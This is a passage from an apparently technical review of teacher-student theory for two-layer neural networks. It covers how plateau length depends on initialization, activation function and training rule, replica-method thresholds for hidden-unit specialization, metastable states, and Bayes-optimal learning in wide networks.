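While r is small, the error hardly changes. The student-teacher overlaps enter the error formula as a sum of arcsines, and on the plateau all the arcsines have the same argument and so the same slope. A rise of r in one overlap and a fall of r/2 in each of two others therefore cancel to first order, leaving a change of roughly a tenth of r². At r = 0.1, with the student vectors inside the space that the teacher vectors span, each student unit has an overlap of 0.36 with its own teacher unit and 0.21 with the other two. It has turned from 55 to 39 degrees away from its teacher unit, while the error has fallen from 0.0203 to 0.0192. This drop would be easy to miss on a plotted loss curve, and at r = 0.01 it is about a hundred times smaller, so the curve doesn't show when recovery begins.

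The overlaps among the student units also change only in proportion to r², so they are no better as an early sign of separation. At r = 0.1, they have dropped from 0.20 to 0.19. Of the quantities in the equations, only the table R shows the separation early, and computing R requires the teacher's weights.

Once the departure is large, the error falls steeply. The matched overlaps rise toward 1, the others decay to zero, and the student vectors grow to full length and become perpendicular to one another. R ends with a single 1 in each row and column. The small initial differences determine which student unit matches which teacher unit.

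Near this final state, the remaining differences shrink exponentially if the learning rate is below a maximum. Saad and Solla's expression for this maximum, accurate for large K, simplifies to $\sqrt{3}\,\pi/K$, or about 1.8 for three units. At higher rates, the student's weights can't converge to the teacher's. Below the maximum, gradient training brings this student to unit recovery, but only after a long plateau where its outputs are good and its units are all alike. Saad and Solla analysed the dynamics near the plateau and near the final state mathematically, and solved for the path between them numerically.

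### What sets the length of the plateau

For small learning rates, the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the learning rate, as the exponent above implies. It depends only logarithmically on the initial asymmetry. Starting from $10^{-12}$, the asymmetry must grow tenfold eleven times to reach 0.1, which takes about 5,500N examples. A random student with 784 inputs starts with overlaps of around 0.04 and, at the same rate, needs only about 200N, or about 160,000 examples. The very long plateau in Saad and Solla's example is due in large part to their starting asymmetry of $10^{-12}$, which would be typical of a network with $10^{24}$ inputs.

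Since the starting overlaps of a random student shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the number of examples needed to leave the plateau grows as $N \log N$. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, found the same logarithmic factor in convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the input. A student with the teacher's kernel size needed a number of examples proportional to the number of features at each position. A student with a larger kernel needed more examples by a logarithmic factor. It first approached a state that is unchanged by reversing the kernel, and could leave only because of random fluctuations in its initial weights.

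This dependence on initialization also limits what the 2019 theorem guarantees. The theorem allows deviations from the equations of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is as large as the asymmetry that triggers the escape, and it fixes the training time T before letting N grow. It therefore confirms the equations for a given initial asymmetry but doesn't by itself determine when a randomly initialized student will separate its units.

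Similar teacher units prolong the plateau much more. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada varied the angle κ between the two vectors of a teacher with two hidden units. The plateau's length grew roughly as $\kappa^{-3}$, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long. They found that, near the symmetric point, the angle λ between the two student vectors grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda \sin^2\kappa$, which alone would make the plateau's length grow as $\kappa^{-2}$. They also expected similar teacher units to bring the student closer to the symmetric point, which would add to the delay. Leaving the plateau also reduces the error less when the teacher units are similar. By the error formula, the plateau error is 0.0116 for perpendicular teacher vectors and 0.0015 for vectors with an overlap of 0.75, an angle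 of 41 degrees.

Saad and Solla report that when the teacher's units differ in importance, the student's units leave the symmetric state one after another, starting with those that match the most important teacher units.

More hidden units also slow the escape. The constant τ approaches 2πK for large K, as long as K remains far below N. The delay is much greater if K grows in proportion to N, because each student unit must then single out one of very many teacher units, each of which contributes little to the output. Zhou and colleagues analysed this case for students and teachers of equal width by splitting the activation function into polynomial parts of increasing degree. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function and then the quadratic part, if there is one, but neither part distinguishes individual units. The units separate because of the lowest-degree part above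 the quadratic. If its degree is ℓ, the number of examples needed grows as $K^{1+\ell/2}$ at a fixed learning rate, apart from logarithmic factors. This is $K^{2.5}$ for the error function and tanh, where ℓ is 3, and $K^3$ for ReLU, where ℓ is 4. Simulations with specially constructed activation functions and up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden units followed this rule.

The activation function also affects whether student units align correctly with teacher units as they separate. The fourth-degree part of ReLU doesn't distinguish a weight vector from its opposite, so a student unit can just as easily turn toward the opposite direction as toward the teacher unit. In simulations with 200 hidden units, ReLU students ended up with some overlaps between matched student and teacher units near 1 and others near −1. Because the output weights were all fixed at 1, the reversed units produced the wrong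 outputs, and the students remained stuck with an error above zero. Students with tanh units, or with ELU units (a smoothed variant of ReLU), aligned correctly.

### Training rules that shorten the plateau

Plain gradient descent is slow to separate two student vectors that nearly coincide, because moving them apart barely changes the output and the gradient in that direction is close to zero. The plateau could therefore reflect a poor training method and be weak evidence about learning from a teacher's outputs.

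Natural gradient descent corrects for this. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the network's outputs, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. A direction that barely affects the output then gets a larger step. In the two-unit network of Inoue and colleagues, the angle λ near the symmetric point grows at a rate proportional to λ under plain gradient descent. Under the natural gradient, the rate is proportional to 1/λ, so the student vectors separate faster when they are closer together. With a sufficiently low learning rate there was almost no plateau, even for similar teacher units, and the student still arrived at the teacher's vectors. Simulations with 1,000 inputs confirmed this. The method is hard to use in practice because computing the matrix exactly requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, inverting it takes a long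 time in large networks, and the inverse doesn't exist where two student vectors coincide.

Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived the update that reduces the generalization error most with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and two hidden units in each network, the plateau was far shorter than with ordinary training. The rule seems to work by lengthening the student vectors and pushing them in opposite directions, which amplifies small asymmetries. Computing the update requires the distribution of the inputs and the student's current overlaps with the teacher. Neither is available in actual training, although Vicente and Caticha suggest that both could be estimated as training proceeds.

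The objection is therefore right that the time a student spends on the plateau depends heavily on the training rule, and a long plateau doesn't mean that the examples lack the information to separate the units. But the objection doesn't affect the conclusion about recovery, since the natural gradient leads to the same teacher units faster. Vicente and Caticha observe that symmetry is useful early in training, because a student that acts as a single unit learns more efficiently from each example until the examples begin to indicate how its units should differ. Symmetry becomes a handicap only later, because a student whose units are exactly alike can never separate them.

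### Inputs with structure

Images and sounds are not made of independent Gaussian numbers. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, tested whether specialization depends on assuming that inputs are. In their hidden manifold model, each input is generated from D independent Gaussian numbers, its latent coordinates. A fixed matrix mixes them into a larger number N of combinations, and a nonlinear function such as the sign function acts on each. The resulting N components are correlated and no longer Gaussian, but only D numbers determine them. Earlier estimates of the equivalent of D in real data are about 14 for the 784-pixel MNIST digits and about 35 for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each.

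The teacher computes its output from the latent coordinates, while the student receives only the N input components. Their weight vectors have different dimensions, so one can't take a scalar product between them. The researchers measured the covariance between the sum that reaches a student unit and the sum that reaches a teacher unit, which equals the usual overlap for plain Gaussian inputs. They showed that these sums are still jointly Gaussian when N and D are both large, provided that the student's weights don't align too closely with the mixing matrix. This is enough to derive equations like Saad and Solla's, although correlations among the inputs make them more complicated.

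Hidden units still specialize in this model. In an example with N = 10,000, D = 100 and two hidden units in each network, the four covariances between student and teacher units stayed roughly equal until P/N reached about 10. Then each student unit became strongly correlated with one teacher unit and only weakly with the other. A search from 1,000 random starting values found only two kinds of fixed point, an unstable one with identical units and one with specialized units. There was still no proof that training always reaches the specialized fixed point from a random start.

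Recovery is less complete than with plain Gaussian inputs. The components give the student only a noisy version of the latent coordinates, so it can't reproduce the teacher's sums exactly. The remaining error increases with the number of latent coordinates. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) also finds the plateau with another kind of input structure, in which variance is spread very unevenly across directions.

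There is only indirect evidence for real images. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of hidden units to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Every network's error first fell to about the level that a single hidden unit can achieve and stayed there for a while. The networks with several units then improved further, and the larger ones improved more. The same pattern appeared with CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST. One would expect this if the hidden units start out alike and later separate. But the labels came from people rather than a teacher network, so the student's units could not be compared with a teacher's.

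## How many examples specialization needs in networks with few hidden units

Saad and Solla's student received a new example at every step. Most students instead train repeatedly on a fixed set of P examples, which may be too small for the hidden units to specialize, however long training lasts. Physicists have calculated how large the set must be when student and teacher both have K hidden units and K is much smaller than the number of inputs N.

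### Counting students instead of following one

The calculation doesn't follow a training run. Physicists consider all possible students at once and give each a probability that depends on its training error $\epsilon_t$, the average error on the P examples:

$$\text{probability} \;\propto\; e^{-\beta P \epsilon_t}$$

This is the Gibbs distribution, which describes physical systems in thermal equilibrium at temperature 1/β. For a student, the temperature represents noise in training. If you add noise of the right strength to every gradient step and train for long enough, the student visits each set of weights with this probability. At zero temperature, only students with the lowest possible training error remain, while at high temperature, students with larger errors also have an appreciable probability.

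A group of students can have low errors and still be improbable, because it is so small. Among random vectors of length 1 with 1,000 components, those that have an overlap of 0.5 with a given teacher vector are about $10^{62}$ times rarer than those at right angles to it. Specialized students are rare for this reason, and only their smaller errors can make up for it. Their advantage grows with the number of examples, because $P\epsilon_t$ is a sum over examples. The free energy F combines the two effects:

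$$\frac{\beta F}{N} = \frac{\beta P}{N}\,\epsilon_g - s$$

Here the entropy s is the logarithm of the volume of students with given overlaps, divided by N. When N is large, almost all the probability belongs to the overlaps with the lowest free energy.

This simple form holds at high temperature, where training and generalization error are equal and P must be very large to outweigh the noise. At lower temperatures, the details of the training set matter, so physicists use the replica method to average over possible training sets. They calculate with n copies of the student and then let n go to zero, a step that isn't rigorous. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) proved the resulting formula for a class of two-layer networks, under one technical assumption.

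### Why P must grow with the number of weights

In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993), Schwarze and Hertz applied the replica method to the original committee machine. Each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and the network outputs the majority value. The generalization error is the share of new inputs that the student misclassifies.

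When the number of examples P is proportional to the input dimension N, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. The student then has in effect only one direction to learn, the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which takes N numbers to specify. Once it has learned this direction, more examples bring almost no improvement as long as P stays proportional to N. According to Aubin and colleagues, the error of the best possible predictions levels off at 0.28, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

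Specialized students become the most probable only when the number of examples, P, is proportional to KN, the number of weights connecting N inputs to K hidden units. For large K, Aubin and colleagues found that a specialized solution first appears at P/(KN) = 7.17 and becomes the most probable at 7.65, where the error of the best predictions drops suddenly. With 1,000 inputs and 20 hidden units, the second threshold is 153,000 examples.

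Schwarze and Hertz found that if all weights are either +1 or −1, each student vector exactly matches a teacher vector as soon as the specialized solution takes over. If the weights can vary continuously, each student vector only comes close to its teacher vector, and the remaining error shrinks gradually as P increases.

### Continuous and abrupt transitions

The sudden drop is an abrupt, or first-order, transition, in which the overlaps jump at a critical number of examples. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the difference between matched and unmatched overlaps grows from zero, and the error curve has a kink instead of a drop. A committee of two sign units with continuous weights has a second-order transition, which Aubin and colleagues located at P/N = 2.04.

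Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, found the same contrast in 1998 for soft committees with error-function units at high temperature. The transition is continuous for two hidden units and abrupt for three or more. Exchanging the matched and unmatched overlaps leaves the free energy unchanged with two units, because it amounts to swapping the student's units, but changes it with three or more.

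*Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) repeated the analysis for ReLU units and found a continuous transition for every K. The table gives the critical values of βP/(KN), the sample ratio multiplied by β because noisier training requires more examples.

| Hidden units | Specialized solution appears | It becomes the most probable | Unspecialized solution ends |
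|---|---|---|---|
| 2 error-function units | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 error-function units | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Many error-function units | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |
| 2 ReLU units | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 ReLU units | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Many ReLU units | 2π ≈ 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Oostwal and colleagues point out that multiplying an activation function by a constant changes the critical values, so only the type of transition can be compared between activation functions. The smaller numbers for ReLU don't mean that ReLU networks need a tenth of the data.

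A short calculation for many hidden units shows why the type differs. Let ρ be the amount by which a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit exceeds its overlap with each of the others. These studies fix the student vectors at length 1 and divide the outputs by $\sqrt{K}$, which divides the errors by K. The free energy per weight is then

$$\frac{\beta P}{KN}\,\epsilon_g(\rho) - \frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

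The second term is the cost of specialized students being rare, and for small ρ it is about $\rho^2/2$. The errors are

$$\text{erf: } \epsilon_g = \frac13 - \frac{1-\rho}{\pi} - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2} \qquad\quad \text{ReLU: } \epsilon_g = \frac14 - \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

With ReLU units, a small ρ lowers the error by about $\rho^2/(4\pi)$. This reduction, multiplied by βP/(KN), exceeds the penalty of $\rho^2/2$ when βP/(KN) is greater than 2π. Slight specialization is then favorable, and ρ increases with the number of examples, from 0.11 when P is 1% above the critical number to 0.33 when it is 10% above.

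With error-function units, a small ρ lowers the error by only $\rho^3/(24\pi)$. For any number of examples, this benefit is smaller than the penalty for specializing if ρ is small enough, so slightly specialized students are always less probable than unspecialized ones. Only strongly specialized students can have a lower free energy than unspecialized ones. At the critical value of 69.1, ρ therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.75. The angle between each student vector and its teacher vector drops from nearly 90 degrees to about 41 degrees, and the error falls from 0.015 to 0.009.

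### Training with little noise

The low-temperature results matter more for practical training. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik used the replica method for large committees of error-function units and found an abrupt transition at every temperature. At zero temperature it occurs at exactly P = KN, where the generalization error jumps to zero. Each example gives the exact value of a smooth function of the weights, so KN examples give as many equations as there are unknown weights. A committee with 784 inputs and 10 hidden units would need 7,840 examples. Committees of sign units with continuous weights have no such jump to zero error, because an output of +1 or −1 gives much less information about the weights.

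For ReLU units, Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated the critical sample ratio at any temperature:

$$\frac{P}{KN} = \frac{2\pi}{\beta} + \frac{\pi-2}{2}$$

This gives a critical ratio of 6.9 at β = 1, 1.2 at β = 10 and 0.57 at zero temperature. Specialization can therefore begin with fewer examples than weights, although the error is still well above zero. Near the transition, ρ grows as the square root of the excess over the critical ratio. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), who treat only high temperature, found that the transition disappears if the number of teacher units is a fixed fraction of N.

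Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, also found a continuous ReLU transition at moderate temperature (β = 10), but an abrupt one near zero temperature. Unlike Afanah and Rosenow, who fix the length of the student vectors, they let it vary and add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Afanah and Rosenow's result is also least informative near zero temperature, because the coefficient in their square-root law shrinks to zero with the temperature. A continuous transition is therefore well supported for noisy training but uncertain for nearly noiseless training.

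### Enough data, but no specialization

All these critical values indicate which students are most probable once training has reached equilibrium, but an actual run may never reach it. With error-function units, the unspecialized solution remains a local minimum of the free energy after the specialized one has become the most probable. The unspecialized solution is then metastable, meaning that training returns to it after small changes to the weights and escapes only through a large, improbable fluctuation. Schwarze and Hertz also found a metastable state in the sign committee for any value of P/(KN), and the time noisy training needs to escape it grows exponentially with network size.

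In a soft committee with finite K, the metastable state eventually ends because a small ρ also lowers the error by about $\rho^2/(8\pi K)$. This outweighs the penalty of $\rho^2/2$ once βP/(KN) exceeds 4πK, the value that Biehl and colleagues derived. The number of examples required is therefore proportional to $K^2N$. For 100 hidden units, it is about 18 times the number at which specialized students become the most probable. Online gradient descent with a small learning rate has almost no noise and plenty of examples, so the same slight reduction in error is enough to make the symmetric plateau unstable.

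Even beyond 4πK, the student may not recover the teacher's units. Oostwal and colleagues found that another local minimum replaces the unspecialized one. There, each student unit overlaps less with one teacher unit than with the others, and the error remains high. This minimum persists however many examples there are.

ReLU networks have a similar second solution, but its error is low. Each student unit points in the opposite direction to its teacher unit, and the other student units each turn slightly toward the teacher vector to make up the linear difference between the two units' outputs. For very large K, this solution has exactly the same error as the correctly aligned one, so we can't tell from the generalization error which one training has reached. In simulations with 50 inputs, four hidden units and 4,800 examples, both states were stable for as long as Oostwal and colleagues observed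 them.

Ordinary training runs also end up in different states. Schwarze and Hertz trained a soft committee with 45 inputs and three tanh units by backpropagation, in 50 runs with different teachers and training sets. Each run consisted of 1,000 passes through the training set. Some runs got stuck in the unspecialized state while others came close to the teacher, and the proportion of the two changed as P grew. The average error therefore decreased smoothly to zero, which makes the transition look continuous.

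Ahr and colleagues trained students with 150 inputs and 10 hidden units on 7,500 examples, five times the number of weights. The errors often stayed nearly constant for long stretches of training. At small learning rates, the errors during these stretches were close to the values calculated from equilibrium theory for either the specialized or the unspecialized state, but the theory couldn't predict which state a run would reach.

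Aubin and colleagues tested approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of every weight together with its uncertainty. For large sign committees, it remains at the error of 0.28 unless P grows at least as fast as $K^2N$, although about $7.65KN$ examples contain enough information to do better. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm with a practical running time beats message passing on this problem. If so, for a wide range of training set sizes, the examples determine the teacher's units approximately, but no practical algorithm can compute them. The range is narrow for two hidden units with weights of +1 or −1, where 1.54N examples determine the teacher exactly and message passing needs 1.99N.

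Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found a smaller gap for gradient descent on soft committees with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units. In principle, 5,000 noise-free examples are enough for perfect predictions, but gradient descent from random weights reached the specialized solution only at about 11,500 examples with ReLU units and 12,500 with error-function units.

With fewer examples and little noise, their students entered what they call a memorization state. In this state, a student's hidden units differ from one another, and students trained on the same examples from different starting weights develop similar units, but these units don't align with the teacher's. So when students share a small training set, agreement between them doesn't prove that they have recovered the teacher's structure. *Expand-and-Cluster* relies on such agreement, but its students had far more data and almost no remaining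 error. Strong weight decay prevents memorization by keeping the student unspecialized, which gives better predictions when examples are scarce. Once there are enough examples for specialization, the best weight decay drops sharply, because a strong penalty would also keep the student's units from aligning with the teacher's.

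## Accurate prediction without recovered units in wide networks

The thresholds for networks with few hidden units assume that K stays far below N. In many practical networks the hidden layer is about as wide as the input, so the number of weights, KN, grows as N². In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues calculated what the best possible student learns in such a network when the number of examples, P, is also of order N². They found a range of P in which this student predicts most of the teacher's output without recovering any hidden units.

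Their simplest teacher has one hidden layer, with output weights $v_n$ that may differ from unit to unit:

$$f(\xi) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{n=1}^{K} v_n\, g(B_n\cdot\xi)$$

The inputs are Gaussian, the vectors $B_n$ are random with lengths close to 1, and the output weights have a mean square of 1. Each training output contains random noise of variance Δ. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so M = K. Many of the simulations use N = 200 and K = 100, which gives 20,000 incoming weights. A sample ratio P/N² of 1 then means 40,000 examples.

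### The best any student could do

A Bayes-optimal student is given the teacher's architecture, the noise level and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, but not the weights themselves. It assigns each possible set of weights a posterior probability proportional to the prior probability of those weights times the likelihood of the observed outputs under them. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood is proportional to the Gibbs factor $e^{-\beta P\epsilon_t}$ with β = 1/Δ. The student predicts by averaging the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

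Averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior gives the lowest average squared error any learner can achieve from the same examples. If those networks have no appreciable overlap with the teacher, the examples don't contain enough information to find the teacher's units, and a better training method wouldn't help.

Averaging over all networks is impractical, but a single random draw from the posterior is enough to measure the optimal error. Given the data, the teacher is statistically equivalent to another draw. The two networks' outputs vary independently around the posterior average, each with a mean squared deviation equal to the optimal error. Their squared difference therefore averages twice the optimal error, so halving the drawn network's measured error gives the optimal error.

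### Parts of the output that don't require the units

Barbier and colleagues split the activation function into Hermite polynomials. After subtracting any constant,

$$g(x) = \mu_1 x + \frac{\mu_2}{2}(x^2-1) + \frac{\mu_3}{6}(x^3-3x) + \dots$$

where the coefficients depend on the function. For Gaussian x with variance 1 the terms are uncorrelated, so each contributes separately to the error. Inserting this sum into the teacher gives

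$$f(\xi) = \frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt{K}}\Big(\sum_n v_n B_n\Big)\cdot\xi \;+\; \frac{\mu_2}{2\sqrt{K}}\Big[\xi^T\Big(\sum_n v_n B_n B_n^T\Big)\xi - \sum_n v_n\Big] + \dots$$

The linear part depends on the teacher's weights only through one vector, which has 200 components in the example above. The quadratic part depends on them only through one symmetric matrix, which has 20,100 distinct entries. With 40,000 examples, a student can learn the vector almost perfectly and the matrix approximately, without recovering the units that produce them.

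The cubic part depends on a three-index table with 1,353,400 distinct entries, far more than the number of examples. But all these entries are determined by the 20,000 weights, so a student that finds the units also obtains the cubic part and every higher part. For a student that hasn't found the units, the higher parts act like extra noise in the outputs.

How much such a student misses depends on the activation function. The table shows how the variance of the teacher's output divides among the parts when the output weights average zero.

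| Activation function | Linear part | Quadratic part | Higher parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| Error function | 95.5% | 0 | 4.5% |
| tanh(2x) | 84% | 0 | 16% |

A student that reproduced only the linear and quadratic parts of a ReLU teacher would account for about 97% of the variance. The other two functions have no quadratic share because their expansions contain only odd powers.

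### The universal phase

Below a critical sample ratio, the Bayes-optimal student learns only these two parts. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error doesn't depend on how the teacher's individual incoming weights are distributed, provided they have mean zero and the same variance. For example, teachers with weights of ±1 and teachers with Gaussian weights give the same error.

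With ReLU units, the error falls gradually during this phase as the student's estimate of the quadratic part improves. With tanh units, there is no quadratic part to learn, and the student needs only about N examples to learn the linear part, which is negligible on this scale. More data therefore don't reduce the error until the critical ratio, where it suddenly drops. In this setting, a student with a flat learning curve may still have more to learn.

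Zhou and colleagues describe the student's weights in this phase for a teacher whose output weights are all equal. A student that has learned both parts satisfies

$$\sum_i J_i = \sum_n B_n, \qquad J^TJ = B^TB$$

where the rows of J and B are the incoming vectors. The second condition holds whenever J = OB for some rotation O, as with squared units, and the first only restricts the choice of O slightly. Each student vector is then a mixture of all the teacher vectors. With 100 hidden units, a typical overlap between a student and a teacher unit is about 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of more than 80 degrees.

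This state differs from the symmetric plateau, where all the student units are alike. A rotation preserves the overall spread of the vectors, so the student's units are about as different from one another as the teacher's. Diversity among a student's hidden units is therefore not evidence that they match the teacher's.

### When units become recoverable

Two kinds of quantity determine the optimal error. One is the match s between the quadratic matrices of student and teacher, which runs from 0 to 1. The others are the overlaps q(v) between matched student and teacher units with output weight v. For output weights that average zero, and without the usual factor of one half, the error is

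$$\epsilon = \frac{\mu_2^2}{2}(1-s) + \Big\langle v^2\,\big[G(1)-G(q(v))\big]\Big\rangle_v, \qquad G(q) = \sum_{\ell\ge 3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,q^\ell$$

In the universal phase, all the overlaps q(v) are zero. The lowest-order term in G is cubic, so a small overlap contributes very little. A unit with an overlap of 0.3 makes 2.7% of the cubic contribution it would make at an overlap of 1, while a unit with an overlap of 0.9 makes 73%. This favors an abrupt transition, as in committees of error-function units.

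Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) presented the first version of the theory in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. They calculated separate free energies for unspecialized and specialized students and placed the threshold where specialized students become more probable. The later version obtains both from a single formula. Afanah and Rosenow had found no transition at this width, but they considered only very noisy training.

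The student first recovers the units with large output weights, because they affect the training outputs more and so take fewer examples to distinguish from the noise. If all output weights are equal, the units specialize together. Barbier and colleagues also studied teachers with four equally common output weights, ±1.34 and ±0.45. The units with the larger weights specialize first and bring most of the improvement, because they account for 90% of the sum of squared output weights. With tanh units, the others follow at a sample ratio of about 5. Gaussian output weights produce a continuous sequence of transitions, and units with output weights near zero remain unrecovered even at high sample ratios.

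Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derived a condition for each unit separately, for activation functions without a quadratic part. Unit n is recoverable if

$$\frac{P}{KN}\cdot\frac{v_n^2}{\Delta+\epsilon} > \lambda$$

where the threshold λ depends only on the activation function. At a given error, a unit with a third of another's output weight needs nine times as many examples. But each recovery also lowers the error ε, and with it the effective noise that hides the remaining units. The overlap of each unit jumps from zero when it crosses the threshold.

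If the output weights decrease in proportion to 1/n, the number of recovered units grows as $\sqrt{P/N}$, so the student recovers twice as many units with four times the data, and the error falls as $1/\sqrt{P}$. Once the student has recovered all the units, the error falls faster, as 1/P, because further examples only refine the weights. The learning curve may therefore look like a smooth power law even though the student acquires the units one at a time.

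### Teachers with several hidden layers

For two hidden layers of tanh units, Barbier and colleagues find that recovery generally starts in the first layer. In their equations, second-layer overlaps can become nonzero only if first-layer overlaps are nonzero too. With 200 inputs, 100 units per layer and Gaussian output weights, the first layer is already partly specialized when the second begins to specialize, at a sample ratio of about 2.8. The first second-layer weights to align are those that belong to units with large output weights and come from influential first-layer units. The influence of first-layer unit m is

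$$u_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K_2}}\sum_n v_n W_{nm}$$

where $K_2$ is the width of the second layer and $W_{nm}$ is the weight from first-layer unit m to second-layer unit n. These sums vary randomly between units even when all the $v_n$ are equal, so some first-layer units are easier to find than others.

With a second layer, the student can also predict without recovering units by partly learning the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix. When the output weights are equal, the student starts to learn the product and the second layer together, in a sharp transition.

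The order isn't always this clear. In Nguyen and Barbier's extension to two hidden layers, the student recovers the first layer and the most important second-layer units in a single jump, when P is of the order of N times the first layer's width. For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues removed the linear part of tanh to keep the calculation manageable. All layers then start to specialize at the same sample ratio, but the overlaps decrease from the first layer to the last. Deeper teachers also need more examples per layer.

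### What is proved and what is derived

Most of this theory comes from a replica-method calculation without a proof. The calculation assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian over new inputs, that each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit, and that random fluctuations in the overlaps are negligible in large networks. Barbier and colleagues checked the first assumption in ReLU networks with 300 inputs and 150 hidden units and found that the measured distributions closely followed the predicted ones.

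Knowing the teacher's output weights provably makes no difference to the optimal error in the limit of large networks. There are only K output weights, compared with KN incoming weights, so they are a vanishing share of what the student has to learn. Many of the simulations fix the student's output weights at the teacher's values for this reason.

The theory is better supported for some activation functions than for others. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formulas are exact for networks with one hidden layer and an activation with no quadratic part, such as tanh, and they have a partial proof for a special case. They are also confident about deep networks whose activations have neither a linear nor a quadratic part. ReLU requires a further approximation for the quadratic matrix. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, an intermediate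 version of this work, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) said they did not expect the formulas to be exact.

The approximate formula can be checked on squared units with Gaussian weights, a case that Xu and others have solved rigorously. The formula predicts some unit recovery when K is smaller than N, but none occurs. The two free energies differ by at most about 1%, so the discrepancy could be a numerical error. Still, it is a reason for some caution about the exact position of the ReLU threshold.

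Nguyen and Barbier's condition for individual units is also heuristic. It assumes that overlaps between unmatched units are small, which they prove only for equal output weights.

### Simulations that start at the teacher

Barbier and colleagues tested the predicted optimal error by drawing networks from the posterior with Monte Carlo sampling. For Gaussian weights they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move through the space of weights. For weights of ±1 they used the Metropolis method, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one. The Gaussian networks had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, and the binary networks had 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. The measured errors and overlaps agreed closely with the theory.

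However, these simulations started from the teacher's own weights. They show that a stable group of students with the predicted error exists near the teacher, but not that a student could find it from the training data. They also don't confirm the threshold's position, which depends on the calculated free energies, because a simulation started at the teacher may stay nearby even where unspecialized students are more probable. Nguyen and Barbier similarly started their simulations with the recoverable student units set to the teacher's values.

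Barbier and colleagues found independent evidence for the universal phase by adapting an algorithm that estimates the quadratic matrix directly and, by construction, can't find individual units. Its error followed the predicted universal error at all sample ratios, including those above the threshold. The algorithm's running time grows only as a power of N (polynomial time).

Another experiment used MNIST digits, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, instead of Gaussian inputs. The 60,000 training images allow a sample ratio of up to 2.9. A random teacher with tanh units generated the outputs, so only the inputs were realistic. For students initialized with the teacher's weights, the error agreed with the theory except at low sample ratios, probably because a few directions in the images vary much more than the rest. The theory covers such correlated inputs only for activation functions without a quadratic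 part.

### Students that start from random weights

An actual student must start without knowing the teacher's weights. Barbier and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights at sample ratios of 2.5 and 3, where specialized students are more probable than unspecialized ones. They used teachers whose output weights had one or four possible values. The error quickly fell to the universal value and stayed there for a long time, which grew exponentially with N. The unspecialized state is therefore metastable here, as it is in committees with few units.

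Students trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, showed the same pattern. They trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples at a sample ratio of 5, with very little noise and trainable output weights. The error stalled close to the universal value with tanh units and at twice that value with ReLU units, which is the error of a single network drawn from the unspecialized part of the posterior. The number of updates needed to escape again grew exponentially with N, and weight decay made no major difference.

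For teachers with incoming weights of ±1 and output weights from a small set of values, random starts never led to specialization. The Metropolis method recovered the teacher's units only when it started from the teacher's weights.

Exponential growth is not always prohibitive in a small network. In the intermediate version's simulations with 150 inputs, tanh students of teachers with equal output weights reached the specialized state from random weights, while ReLU students remained in the universal state. The exponential law is extrapolated from networks small enough to simulate, and nobody has proved that every fast algorithm must fail. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the universal error is the best achievable in polynomial time for these teachers.

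Gaussian output weights may make the task easier because the strongest units stand out. At high sample ratios, Adam's error, halved for comparison with the theory, fell below the universal value. The tests were too small to show whether training time still grows exponentially. The evidence that learning can be computationally infeasible even with sufficient data is therefore strong for teachers whose output weights take only a few distinct values, but inconclusive for teachers whose output weights vary continuously.

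In networks with two hidden layers, the state reached from a random start depended on the training method. At a sample ratio of 4, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo recovered the first layer but not the second, a state the theory also predicts. It moved towards full recovery only in networks with 50 inputs. Adam stalled at the universal error as N grew and recovered neither layer.

### Training on fresh examples

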